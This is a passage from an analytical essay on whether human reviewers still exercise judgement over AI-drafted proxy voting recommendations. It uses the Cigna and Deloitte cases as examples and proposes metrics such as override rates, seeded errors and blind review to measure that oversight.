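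However, a trainee endoscopist with AI still practises the whole job of steering the camera, searching the bowel and deciding what to do about each marked spot, and gets extra feedback while doing it. A junior analyst who receives a finished recommendation gets no practice at selecting or weighing facts. Junior analysts would probably learn more from software that commented on their own drafts, which is closer to how the endoscopy trainees used AI.

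### When approved drafts become the standard

Firms need examples of good recommendations to train a drafting system or to test whether a new version is better than the old one. Past recommendations that a person approved are an obvious and plentiful source.

Suppose a system drafts 1,000 recommendations and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers correct 40 of the errors and approve the other 60, which stay in the archive. The firm then tests two new systems against the archive. The first gets every recommendation right but scores 94% because its answers differ from the 60 approved errors. The second repeats those errors, gets everything else right, and scores 100%, so a manager who trusts the scores will buy the worse system.

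Reviewers will then see fewer conflicts between new drafts and old decisions, and override fewer drafts. Managers could take this as proof that the software has improved, and cut review time again.

An analyst who is unsure about a company's pay plan may look up last year's recommendation and find that the firm supported the same plan. If software wrote that recommendation and a hurried colleague approved it, the analyst may mistake the software's earlier answer for a second opinion.

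The size of the problem depends on the kind of error. A system is unlikely to learn random slips, such as a mistyped salary, because they follow no pattern, but it could learn a consistent mistake, such as misclassifying Japanese outside directors. Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers missed far more mistakes of this kind than typing errors. If professionals show even part of that difference, the errors left after review will tend to be the ones a new system can learn. This is still a prediction. A firm could avoid most of the problem by testing its systems on cases that people had decided without a draft.

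### Cigna's bulk denials

The lawsuits against Cigna, an American health insurer, concern reviewers who allegedly had almost no part in the decision. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported that Cigna's doctors were signing off on denials in batches without opening the patients' files. The denials came from PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a program that checks whether a treatment matches the patient's diagnosis.

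Patients sued that July. They allege that Cigna used the program to reject hundreds of thousands of claims automatically, although California law requires an individual examination of each one, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Reviewing 200,000 claims at six minutes each would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for 11 full-time doctors.

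The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed, but dismissed the claims for denied benefits and let the patients amend them. The judge also agreed with Cigna that three of the patients lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

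The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) had six named plaintiffs. Only two appear in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which lawyers for both sides filed on 24 August 2026. By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The lawyers asked the judge to give the patients until 29 October to request class certification, with the last brief on the request due in March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

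If the allegations are true, Cigna's process never gave its doctors a real review to do, so the case is not an example of reviewers gradually becoming less careful. It is more relevant to a firm that plans to release its routine voting recommendations in batches. Such a firm could accurately report that a qualified person had approved every recommendation, even if nobody had read them.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

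Deloitte Australia's errors are better documented, because the Australian government has released much of the correspondence. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm for about A$440,000 to review a system that applies automated penalties to people on welfare. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025.

The team had instructions to check AI output. In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte (2025) wrote that every member had taken training on the importance of reviewing all output against source materials. The department had agreed that the team could use AI to analyse computer code. Near the end of the project, the team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others.

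Deloitte's chief executive was more critical in her apology to the department on 14 October, accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts could be true if staff read the output without comparing it with the sources. The team may have considered citation formatting clerical work that needed little checking, though neither letter gives this explanation.

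Chris Rudge, an outside researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed a citation to a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He told reporters he knew at once that something was wrong because he had never heard of the book, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. He later found up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a federal judge, and alerted the media. Rudge was suspicious of the title because he knew the field. A reviewer without that background could still have searched for the book, but would have had to check everything or guess where to look.

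Some of the errors were harder to find than a citation of a nonexistent book. On 22 August a senior official at the department emailed a journalist's questions to Deloitte (Rishniw, 2025, *Urgent response requested*). One question concerned a real article by Terry Carney that Deloitte had cited under the wrong title. The journalist wrote that Deloitte had used the article to justify principles for designing the system, although Carney argued against placing excessive conditions on welfare. A reviewer could correct the title in a minute, but would have to read the article to see whether it supported the claim. Five days later the journalist sent more questions, this time about citations of court cases (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025).

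Deloitte then carried out a second review under its chief risk officer. It corrected the citations and the court summary, and said its findings and recommendations had not changed. According to the web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department published the new version on 3 October, but replaced it on 3 February 2026 with a further corrected version. The second review seems to have missed some errors, even though it was designed to find them.

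CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the original contract's value. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) adds that in December the Department of Finance was reviewing whether the firm should remain an approved supplier.

Similar problems have since turned up in other Deloitte reports. A Canadian government paid just under $1.6 million for one, which a nursing professor said cited her as an author of a paper that does not exist (Fortune, 2025). In October 2026 internet users found errors in a report on merging universities in Western Australia (Times Higher Education, *Revise and resubmit*, 2026). The errors included fake references and wrong sums, and the state government wanted its money back (Stanciuc, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, 2026). The government later suspended Deloitte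 from most state contracts for three months (Head Topics, *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*), although officials said the errors did not affect the main findings.

Training and a public apology evidently didn't prevent another failure a year later. But the cases don't show that Deloitte's reviewers were getting worse, because nobody knows how many of its other reports contain such errors. Outsiders tend to check public reports on controversial subjects. An investor may never share the voting recommendations its own software drafts, so outsiders like Rudge couldn't read them.

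### Where the freed time goes

Supporters of automation can reasonably reply that people should never have spent so much time on routine items. Few clients benefit when a skilled analyst confirms a recommendation to approve an auditor everyone supports. If software handles that work, analysts can read merger agreements and talk to companies. In the illustration, even half the original staff could spend 41 minutes on each difficult item.

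The evidence that this happens in voting is encouraging but limited. In Hu and colleagues' data, funds with custom policies seem to have shifted some of their attention to contentious meetings. But this was before 2018, and the automation at that time consisted of fixed rules. The funds may also have given little thought to the ballots they submitted by hand.

People in other fields have used AI without giving difficult cases more attention. The financial analysts who adopted FactSet's platform used it to widen their coverage, and their forecasts got worse. The crowdworkers in Beck and colleagues' study spent no extra time on wrong figures, presumably because they couldn't tell which ones needed it. AI doesn't always free up time, either. In the Norwegian trial, both groups of doctors took longer to inspect the bowel with AI.

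Staffing will largely determine whether voting reviewers get more time for difficult items. In the illustration, a firm that keeps all ten reviewers has 101 minutes for each difficult item, while a firm with the same software that keeps five has 41. If the second firm also doubles the number of meetings it covers, the figure falls to 11 minutes.

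## How to measure whether reviewers still decide

A firm can keep all its reviewers, give them plenty of time for difficult items and still not know whether they exercise any discretion. The override rate, the share of reviewed recommendations that the reviewer changes, is almost impossible to interpret on its own, though managers will probably look at it first because it is easy to calculate.

### The same override rate from good and bad review

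Suppose two investors each review 10,000 drafts in a season and change 120 of them. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes that every change corrected a mistake:

| | Investor A | Investor B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 120 | 400 |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong drafts approved | 0 | 280 |
| Override rate | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Share of errors caught | 100% | 30% |

The rate also doesn't show whether overrides create mistakes. If half of another investor's 120 changes were wrong, its override rate would also be 1.2%, even though its review produced no net improvement.

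*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often people correct a model, why, and how long they spend on it. It also says that firms should read individual cases, and warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight. A target for overrides would not help, since reviewers could meet it by changing votes that nobody disputes.

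The override rate is more useful when compared with an estimate of how often the system is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that generative models write and test, proposes this comparison and argues that a person who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing, regardless of the firm's stated procedures.

Finding the errors that reviewers missed requires checking the drafts they approved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping. Investor B could ask experienced analysts to pick 500 of its 9,880 approved drafts at random and decide each vote again from the company's filings, without seeing the draft. They should find about 14 wrong votes, which would give a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 4.6% of approvals, or roughly 165 to 460 missed errors over the season. At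 Investor A, the same audit would find none. The drawback is that the audit would take 250 hours, at half an hour per item.

### Formulas for reliance on a draft

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Many of these counted over-reliance and under-reliance separately. For voting, the two rates are:

*Acceptance of wrong advice = wrong drafts approved ÷ wrong drafts reviewed*

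*Rejection of correct advice = correct drafts changed ÷ correct drafts reviewed*

Investor B's reviewers accepted 280 of 400 wrong drafts (70%) and rejected none of the 9,600 correct ones. A firm needs both figures, because a reviewer who rejected every draft would accept no wrong ones but would also reject all the correct ones.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow a machine's advice from how well they distinguish its good advice from its bad. Suppose the system is wrong 4% of the time, and one reviewer changes 10% of wrong drafts and 10% of correct ones. That reviewer does no better than someone choosing drafts to change at random. A second reviewer who changes 60% of wrong drafts and 1% of correct ones is far better, yet has an override rate of only 3.4%, compared with 10% for the first.

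A reviewer who approves a wrong draft may have followed it, or may have reached the same wrong view alone. To tell which, a firm has to know what people decide without the draft. It can split a set of items at random between reviewers who see the draft and reviewers who work blind, and calculate:

*Fall in disagreement = share of drafts that blind reviewers disagree with − share of drafts that the other reviewers change*

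Suppose blind reviewers disagree with the draft on 18% of contentious items, and reviewers who see the draft change it on 5%. Seeing the draft has then changed the vote on at least 13 of every 100 contentious items. This measure can be used without knowing the correct answer, so it is especially useful for case-by-case items. But it measures only influence, and reviewers were wise to follow the draft if it was right on most of those 13 items.

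It also helps to know how often competent people disagree when neither has seen the other's answer. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports on firearms examiners in Houston, where the second examiner normally sees the first one's notes and conclusions. The laboratory hid them in 40 cases, and in eight of those the two examiners reached different conclusions, which they then settled by discussion. The paper gives no matching figure for ordinary checks, so we don't know how much seeing the first examiner's work reduces disagreement, and the examiners knew they were working blind. Still, if trained examiners differ on a fifth of cases about physical evidence, an investor whose second readers almost never disagree about executive pay has reason to wonder why.

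Firms that know the right answers can learn more by recording each reviewer's vote before and after the draft appears. When a vote has two options and the reviewer disagrees with the draft, exactly one of them is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two formulas for these cases:

*Relative AI reliance = switches to a correct draft ÷ cases where the reviewer was wrong and the draft right*

*Relative self-reliance = correct judgements kept ÷ cases where the reviewer was right and the draft wrong*

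Suppose reviewers initially disagree with the draft on 40 items. The draft is right on 25 of them, and the reviewers switch on 22, so their relative AI reliance is 88%. The reviewers are right on the other 15 but keep their judgement on only seven, so their relative self-reliance is 47%. They usually accept good advice, but they also abandon more than half of their own correct judgements when the draft contradicts them. Neither pattern can be seen from their final agreement with the draft alone, which is 30 items out of 40.

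Nobody has established what a good score would be for a professional. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise. A firm could start with a simpler test, described in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), that compares how accurate people are with AI and alone. The firm should also compare the reviewed votes with the unreviewed drafts.

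### Deciding which votes are wrong

All of these rates except the fall in disagreement depend on a correct answer, and a vote on a pay plan may not have one.

Factual errors, such as a wrong salary for the chief executive or a wrong code for the type of proposal, are the easiest to agree on. A firm can also include omissions in the test if everyone agrees that the draft needed the missing fact. But a reviewer who catches every factual error may still approve any conclusion the draft reaches, so a test based only on facts measures how well reviewers check facts more than whether they use their own judgment.

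Clear breaches of policy bear a little more directly on the vote itself. If a client's policy is to oppose directors who sit on more than four boards and the draft supports one who sits on five, the draft is wrong whatever the reviewer thinks of busy directors. Breaches are this clear only when the rule is firm. Lee and Souther sort ISS's guidelines on shareholder proposals into rules without exceptions, rules with listed exceptions, rules that "generally" apply and case-by-case guidelines. The looser the wording, the harder it is to find a clear breach, and a draft can almost never clearly breach a case-by-case guideline.

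A breach test also can't show whether the policy itself is right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that checking a product against its specification can't reveal a mistake in the specification, and that only the people the product serves can decide what they want. If the four-board limit is a bad rule, reviewers who enforce it perfectly will still score 100%.

For case-by-case items, a firm can use a panel of three experienced analysts who read the filings and vote without seeing the draft or one another's answers. If each has an 80% chance of finding the better vote and their mistakes are independent, the majority will find it about 90% of the time. Analysts who trained at the same firm will share some habits, so the true figure is probably lower.

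Items on which the panel was unanimous tend to be the clear cases, so scoring reviewers only on those would make the test easier than their actual work. When the panel splits, either vote is defensible, so the firm can leave the vote unscored and check whether the reviewer noticed the consideration that divided the panel.

### Estimating detection with seeded errors

Real errors may be rare, and finding the ones reviewers missed takes a long audit. A firm can instead place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the review queue to see whether reviewers catch them. If they catch 33 of 60, the detection rate is 55%.

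Sixty is a small sample, so the estimate needs a margin. Wilson's method, which behaves well with small samples, gives this interval:

*( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )*

Here *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of seeded errors and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.55 and *n* = 60, the interval is about 42% to 67%.

If seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones, a firm whose reviewers corrected 120 real errors could use this catch rate to estimate how many they missed. At a catch rate of 55%, the system made about 218 errors and the reviewers missed about 98. The interval around that rate gives a range of about 59 to 162 missed errors. Under the same assumption, the result fits neither Investor A, which caught 100% of errors, nor Investor B, which caught 30%.

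Narrower estimates require many more errors. The firm needs about 380 for a margin of 5 percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in detection from 55% to 45% between two seasons, it needs about 390 in each. Scores for individual reviewers are even less precise. If ten people share the 60 errors equally and one of them catches three out of six, the interval for that person is 19% to 81%, which is too wide to use in a performance review. The real margins are also wider than the formula gives, because it treats all errors as independent, and errors reviewed by the same person are not fully independent.

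The result also depends on which errors the firm plants. Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers caught 82% of typing errors and invented numbers but 31% of broken definitions. They would score 69% if three-quarters of the planted errors were the easy kind and 44% if three-quarters were the hard kind. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore recommends a separate rate, with its own interval, for each kind of error.

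It also recommends matched controls, which are similar items with no fault. Reviewers who know about the test may start to see errors where there are none. If they catch 55% of errors but also change 10% of correct drafts, at Investor B they would correct 220 votes and spoil 960.

### Making seeded errors realistic

*Blind testing in firearms* explains why announced tests can inflate accuracy. The test items don't look like routine casework, and people may behave differently when they know it's a test. Since 2015, the Houston laboratory has tried to avoid both problems by sending fake cases through its normal workflow. A quality team separate from the analysts prepares these cases, aiming for about 5% of each section's monthly casework.

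By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of these cases and recognised 51 as tests. They spotted some because the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, and one because a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a fake and fines them $1 for a wrong guess. It uses their reasons to improve later tests. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

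The analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily. That result depends on how "satisfactory" was defined, and it could reflect an excellent laboratory or easy tests. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work. The quality team also made mistakes, such as contaminating a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst who reported both drugs was right. A voting firm should expect some answers in its own test to be disputed, and should let reviewers challenge them.

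Airports insert images of fake weapons and bombs into X-rays of real luggage. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to judge how realistic 600 of these images were. The screeners found 34% unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a purse, where no attacker would leave it. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of the fakes on average. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this rate overstates how well screeners would detect real threats, but still consider it suitable for comparing them with each other.

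One way to test whether reviewers still decide is to plant a flaw in an AI-drafted voting recommendation. Listing the chief executive's salary as $10 would be too easy to spot. It would be more realistic to delete the sentence explaining why she received a second share award and keep the rest of the draft fluent and correct.

People also miss rare targets more often than common ones, which is one reason airports insert fake threats. Planting errors can therefore improve the detection rate it is supposed to measure. If the firm stops, it can't assume reviewers will still catch 55% of errors.

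Even realistic planted errors may differ from the errors the system makes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a ratio that amounts to the share of the system's own errors that reviewers miss, divided by the share of independently planted errors that they miss. If Investor B's reviewers miss 70% of the system's errors and 45% of planted ones, the ratio is 1.6. The reviewers may share a blind spot with the system, or the planted errors may be too easy to catch. In either case, the 55% detection rate for planted errors would greatly overstate how well the reviewers catch the system's errors, since they catch only 30% of those. The paper predicts a higher ratio when reviewers see the machine's answer before forming their own, but nobody has tested this.

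### Removing seeded errors before the vote

A planted mistake that reaches a ballot causes a wrong vote. This could easily happen on a platform that submits ballots automatically several days before the meeting. The firm should therefore keep the correct draft separately, mark the false one so that the platform cannot submit it, and restore the correct version as soon as the reviewer finishes. The correct version then needs a second review, because the first reviewer approved or changed a different document. Before the submission date, someone should count the planted errors to confirm that all have been withdrawn. If the firm planted 60 and has withdrawn 59, no ballot should go out until it finds the last one.

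The firm must also keep copies of the false draft from reaching clients or staying in an archive it uses to train its next system. Firms could avoid most of these risks by using past meetings, but a reviewer might remember the vote or look up the result.

### Indirect signs of review

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, compared catching errors with several signs of attention. They gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The defective code passed the basic checks, which the programmers knew didn't cover every requirement. The programmers found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Asking voting reviewers whether they feel sure is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

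Time spent was a better guide. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Part of that gap must be time spent repairing the defect, so the figures don't show that five more minutes would have helped those who missed it.

In voting, a very short review is more informative than a long one. A reviewer who approves a 40-page share plan in 15 seconds has not read it, but one who takes 20 minutes may have been away from their desk. Reviewers who know that the firm measures time can also leave the draft open without reading it.

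Edits to the written reasons are easy to count but also easy to fake. A reviewer can replace "significant" with "substantial", or ask a language model to rewrite the paragraph. Edits that add a fact from the filing or change the weight of a factor are better evidence, but someone has to read the edits to identify them. Counting keystrokes would be misleading. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, typing speed did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones, and participants who caught the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%). Eye movements were not a reliable sign of whether a participant had caught the defect either.

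Records of which documents a reviewer opened, like records of time spent, are better evidence that a review was inadequate than that it was careful. Someone who never opened the proxy statement is unlikely to have noticed what the draft left out, unless they already knew the company. But opening the file doesn't show that the reviewer read it, and reviewers can learn to open files just to create a record.

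A firm can identify reviewers who approve everything by comparing override rates. If it assigns items at random and each person reviews 1,000 with an average override rate of 1.2%, chance alone will usually produce between 5 and 19 overrides per reviewer. A reviewer with none, or with 40, deserves a closer look, though either might be the best on the team. Once reviewers know about the comparison, they can avoid notice by keeping their override rates close to the average.

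A change in the override rate is particularly hard to interpret after a model update. If the rate halves, the new model may be making fewer mistakes, or it may be giving more persuasive reasons for the same mistakes. A manager who wants the update to look successful can point to the lower rate either way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring again after every change of model or supplier. The firm could use seeded errors of equal difficulty before and after the update, and audit a sample of approvals from each period.

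Tests should also not come just after reviewers have been shown their mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that seeding errors close together would overstate how well reviewers usually catch them.

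### What outsiders can learn from voting records

Clients, researchers and journalists don't have access to a firm's review queue, but in the United States they can see how funds voted from a public filing called Form N-PX. The SEC's *Amendments to Form N-PX and Say-on-Pay Vote Disclosure* describes changes that made these filings easier to analyse from 2024. Funds now use a machine-readable format, list items in the same order and wording as the company's proxy card, and sort them into categories. Investment managers with discretion over at least $100 million must also file, but only for votes on executive pay.

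An outsider can compare these records with a proxy adviser's recommendations, which is how researchers identified robo-voting. But routine items can hide a fund's independence. Suppose a fund votes on 1,000 items, 950 of them routine, and agrees with ISS on every routine item and half of the other 50. It disagrees with ISS on only 2.5% of all items, less than the 5% that Lee and Souther require of an active voter, even though it disagreed on half of the items that could show any independence.

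Brian Daly of the SEC made a better comparison when he asked whether clients should be concerned about an investment adviser whose record on non-routine matters is nearly identical to a proxy adviser's standard policy. Outsiders still need the recommendations to make that comparison, but Lee and Souther had ISS's only up to 2021, and custom recommendations are generally private. New voting arrangements will complicate the records further. A fund that copies other shareholders' votes or passes the choice to its own investors, as the SEC has said funds may agree to do, does not exercise discretion over each item or claim to.

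When recommendations come from an in-house system, outsiders have nothing to compare the votes with. *New Proxy Advisor Developments* (Walsh, 2026) describes plans for JPMorgan's Proxy IQ to analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers. Outsiders can look up how JPMorgan's funds voted but not what Proxy IQ recommended, so the voting records could look similar whether a portfolio manager changed 50 drafts or none.

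Researchers could try to reconstruct the drafts by giving a language model the investor's published policy. But Lee and Souther reached 75% agreement with ISS's guidelines. At that rate, an investor that approved every draft would appear to have overridden a quarter of them.

Breaches of an investor's own published policy may be a better lead. If a fund says it opposes directors who sit on more than four boards and then supports one who sits on five, either someone made an exception or nobody noticed. One case proves little, but thirty in the same country would suggest that the software miscounts board seats there and that reviewers have been approving the result.

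### Logs and disclosures that would help

Investment advisers already have to keep some records of their proxy voting so that the SEC can check whether they follow its rules, as Seward & Kissel's *Revisiting RIA Proxy Voting Responsibilities* points out. To show whether a person decided, a log would need more than the final vote:

- the original draft, with its reasons and the version of the model, policy and instructions that produced it
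- any judgement the reviewer recorded before seeing the draft
- when the reviewer opened the draft and its sources, and when they approved or changed it
- the reason for the decision, including the reason for approving a contentious draft
- the vote that the platform actually submitted, and whether a person or a timer submitted it

The original draft is the most important record to keep, because nobody can calculate any of the rates in this section if the system overwrites the draft when a reviewer edits it. The log should also be hard to alter, since a firm under investigation would have a motive to change it.

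Investors could publish a yearly summary without revealing individual drafts. For contentious items, it might give the number of drafts, the number that people changed, and the results of an audit of approvals. It might also give the detection rate for each kind of seeded error, with its uncertainty interval and the corresponding rate for controls. Publishing only the override rate, the share of drafts that people changed, would be a mistake because firms could raise it by making harmless changes. Firms could also raise the detection rate by planting easy errors, so an outside auditor should choose the errors and hold the answer key.

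If investors published the drafts after each meeting, anyone could compare them with the votes on Form N-PX. Investors could fairly object that this would help companies write proxy statements to suit the software. Giving the drafts to an auditor or regulator in confidence would avoid this, but the public would have to trust someone else's reading of them. As a compromise, investors could release a random sample a year later, after they have changed their model or its instructions.

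## Review procedures that keep human judgement independent

A firm whose reviewers approve too many wrong drafts can change what the reviewers see and when. For instance, it could hide the draft until they have voted, or stop the platform from filling in contested items. Experiments on such procedures have had mixed results, and the effective ones take time, so a firm has to choose which votes to use them on.

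### Explanations, warnings and forced thinking

The easiest remedies keep the draft and add an explanation or a confidence score. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared these with "cognitive forcing", designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. The simulated AI's suggested ingredient was wrong a quarter of the time.

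Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a warning about how unsure the AI was. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The results for picking the right ingredient were:

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
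| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With forcing, people gave the right answer more than three times as often when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Over all questions, the two groups with AI scored about the same, so forcing probably led people to reject some good suggestions too. The confidence warning made no significant difference. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on the AI.

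Later results have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing has made automation bias worse in some studies.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest. In one study, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more. Full explanations did badly in the meal experiment, but they probably did better here because a person can check a marked path at a glance. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations helped only when checking an answer took less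 effort than finding it.

### Recording a vote before the draft appears

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) sets out a form of blind review for accountants. The software hides the model's output until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100%.

In the 20 May example, the analyst would read the proxy statement and the company's reply, then record "For" at 70% confidence because the second award replaced shares from an earlier job. The analyst would see the draft, which recommends voting "Against", only after recording this judgement. They could then ask why the draft doesn't mention the reply.

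*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for reading the source first. In the study, 278 people rated products using customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews, in random order. The summary had more influence on people who read it first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summary sometimes swayed them more. Rating consumer products is very different from voting on a merger, but an analyst who already plans to read both documents can read the filing first without extra work.

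Voting before seeing the draft adds more work for reviewers who would otherwise have read only the draft, because a blind vote is of little use unless they have read the filing. A reviewer in a hurry can also type "For" just to unlock the draft. Asking reviewers to give the evidence for their vote makes this harder, though not impossible.

People may also cling to a bad first answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* leaves open whether its procedure would reduce harmful reliance or entrench mistakes, since nobody has tested it on accountants. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases, from 27 people, in which a person's first answer to a puzzle differed from the AI's. The more confident people had been, the less likely they were to switch (odds ratio 0.58), even after the researchers controlled for whether each answer was right.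 This exploratory analysis used a small sample, but it suggests that confidence makes people keep wrong answers as well as right ones. When a reviewer and a draft disagree on an important vote, a third person should probably look at the evidence.

The firm should also keep the analyst's recorded vote away from the model. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that a doctor's opinion can make a model's advice better or worse. If the drafting software has access to the analyst's vote and then produces a matching recommendation, the record appears to show two independent opinions when the firm has only one.

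### Evidence without a recommendation

Software can also collect the facts without making a recommendation. Benk and Miller (2026) tested this in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* by asking 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Others could explore the evidence and its uncertainties but got no recommendation.

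Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. However, compared with people who had no AI, those given a recommendation said "yes" on weaker evidence, while those shown only the evidence kept roughly the same standard. Adding an explanation to the recommendation, or tools for exploring alternatives, did not remove the shift. Participants who knew more about the task shifted just as much.

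The evidence-only group took 48.5 seconds per item, two-thirds longer than the 28.9 seconds for those who simply received a recommendation, and was not measurably more accurate. The experiment is therefore a weak argument for removing recommendations everywhere. Showing reviewers only the evidence makes more sense where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as when a fund accepts a low offer for a company it could have kept.

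Reviewers who see only the evidence still depend on how it was selected. If the software never collected the company's reply, that reply will be missing from both the evidence screen and the draft. Highlighting can also steer people. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made more mistakes when an AI gave them a wrong suggestion, whether as a label, written reasoning or highlighted text. When the wrong suggestion was only a label, tutors answered 66% of the questions incorrectly and members of the public about 76%.

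Software could instead lead the analyst through the decision. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) compared analyses prefilled by AI with analyses that professionals and AI built step by step. The step-by-step process produced a broader analysis, with more attention to the other party's position, and participants felt it took less effort. For a pay vote, the software might ask what each award was for, wait for an answer and then show the relevant passages.

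### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

If a firm asks reviewers for reasons only when they override the AI's draft, approving is easier than overriding, as it was for the crowdworkers in Beck and colleagues' study. The firm should require the same effort for either decision.

A useful reason has to contain something the draft does not. "Two large awards in one year" repeats the case against the pay plan. "The company says the second award replaced forfeited shares, but it was worth $3 million more than those shares" shows that the reviewer read the reply and did a calculation. A firm could ask every reviewer to name the strongest fact against their vote, which takes a few minutes if they have read the filing.

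There is little direct evidence that this works. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists stating reasons for acceptance or rejection among the methods that have reduced over-reliance. But it also says Buçinca and colleagues showed that asking people why the AI might be wrong reduces over-reliance, though their published comparison did not test this.

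Reviewers could get around the rule by asking a language model for a reason, or they may reuse a few stock sentences. A senior colleague would have to check a sample of the reasons against the filings and send back those that could apply to any company.

### A second reviewer or an assigned opponent

Two reviewers who each miss 45% of errors would together miss only about 20% if their mistakes were independent. Their mistakes will be much less independent if both start from the same draft, or if the second reviewer sees what the first decided. A firm can at least hide the first reviewer's decision from the second, as the Houston laboratory did in its blind checks.

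Evidence is mixed on whether adding a second searcher helps in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in luggage. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a second searcher made people less prone to miss rare targets and another in which it did not. The paper adds that using two searchers may be prohibitively expensive in practice.

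An assigned opponent instead makes the best case for the vote the draft rejected. On the 20 May pay plan, the opponent would look for reasons to support the company and so would have a good chance of finding its reply. The studies of double reading did not test this arrangement. If the same person always objects, colleagues may learn to discount the objections, so firms should rotate the role.

A human opponent should work from the filing and write the case against the draft before reading it. Software can write an opposing draft in seconds, and reading both drafts will at least show a reviewer that the model can produce a case for either side. But a model that missed the reply the first time may miss it again.

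### Sending the right items to people

Blind review of 30,000 items a season is impractical, so most investors would have to select items for it by stakes and novelty. Stakes depend on the size of the holding, the money involved and how close the vote is likely to be. Novel items include those no rule covers and deals with terms the firm has not seen before, such as the disclosure clause in the medical device sale.

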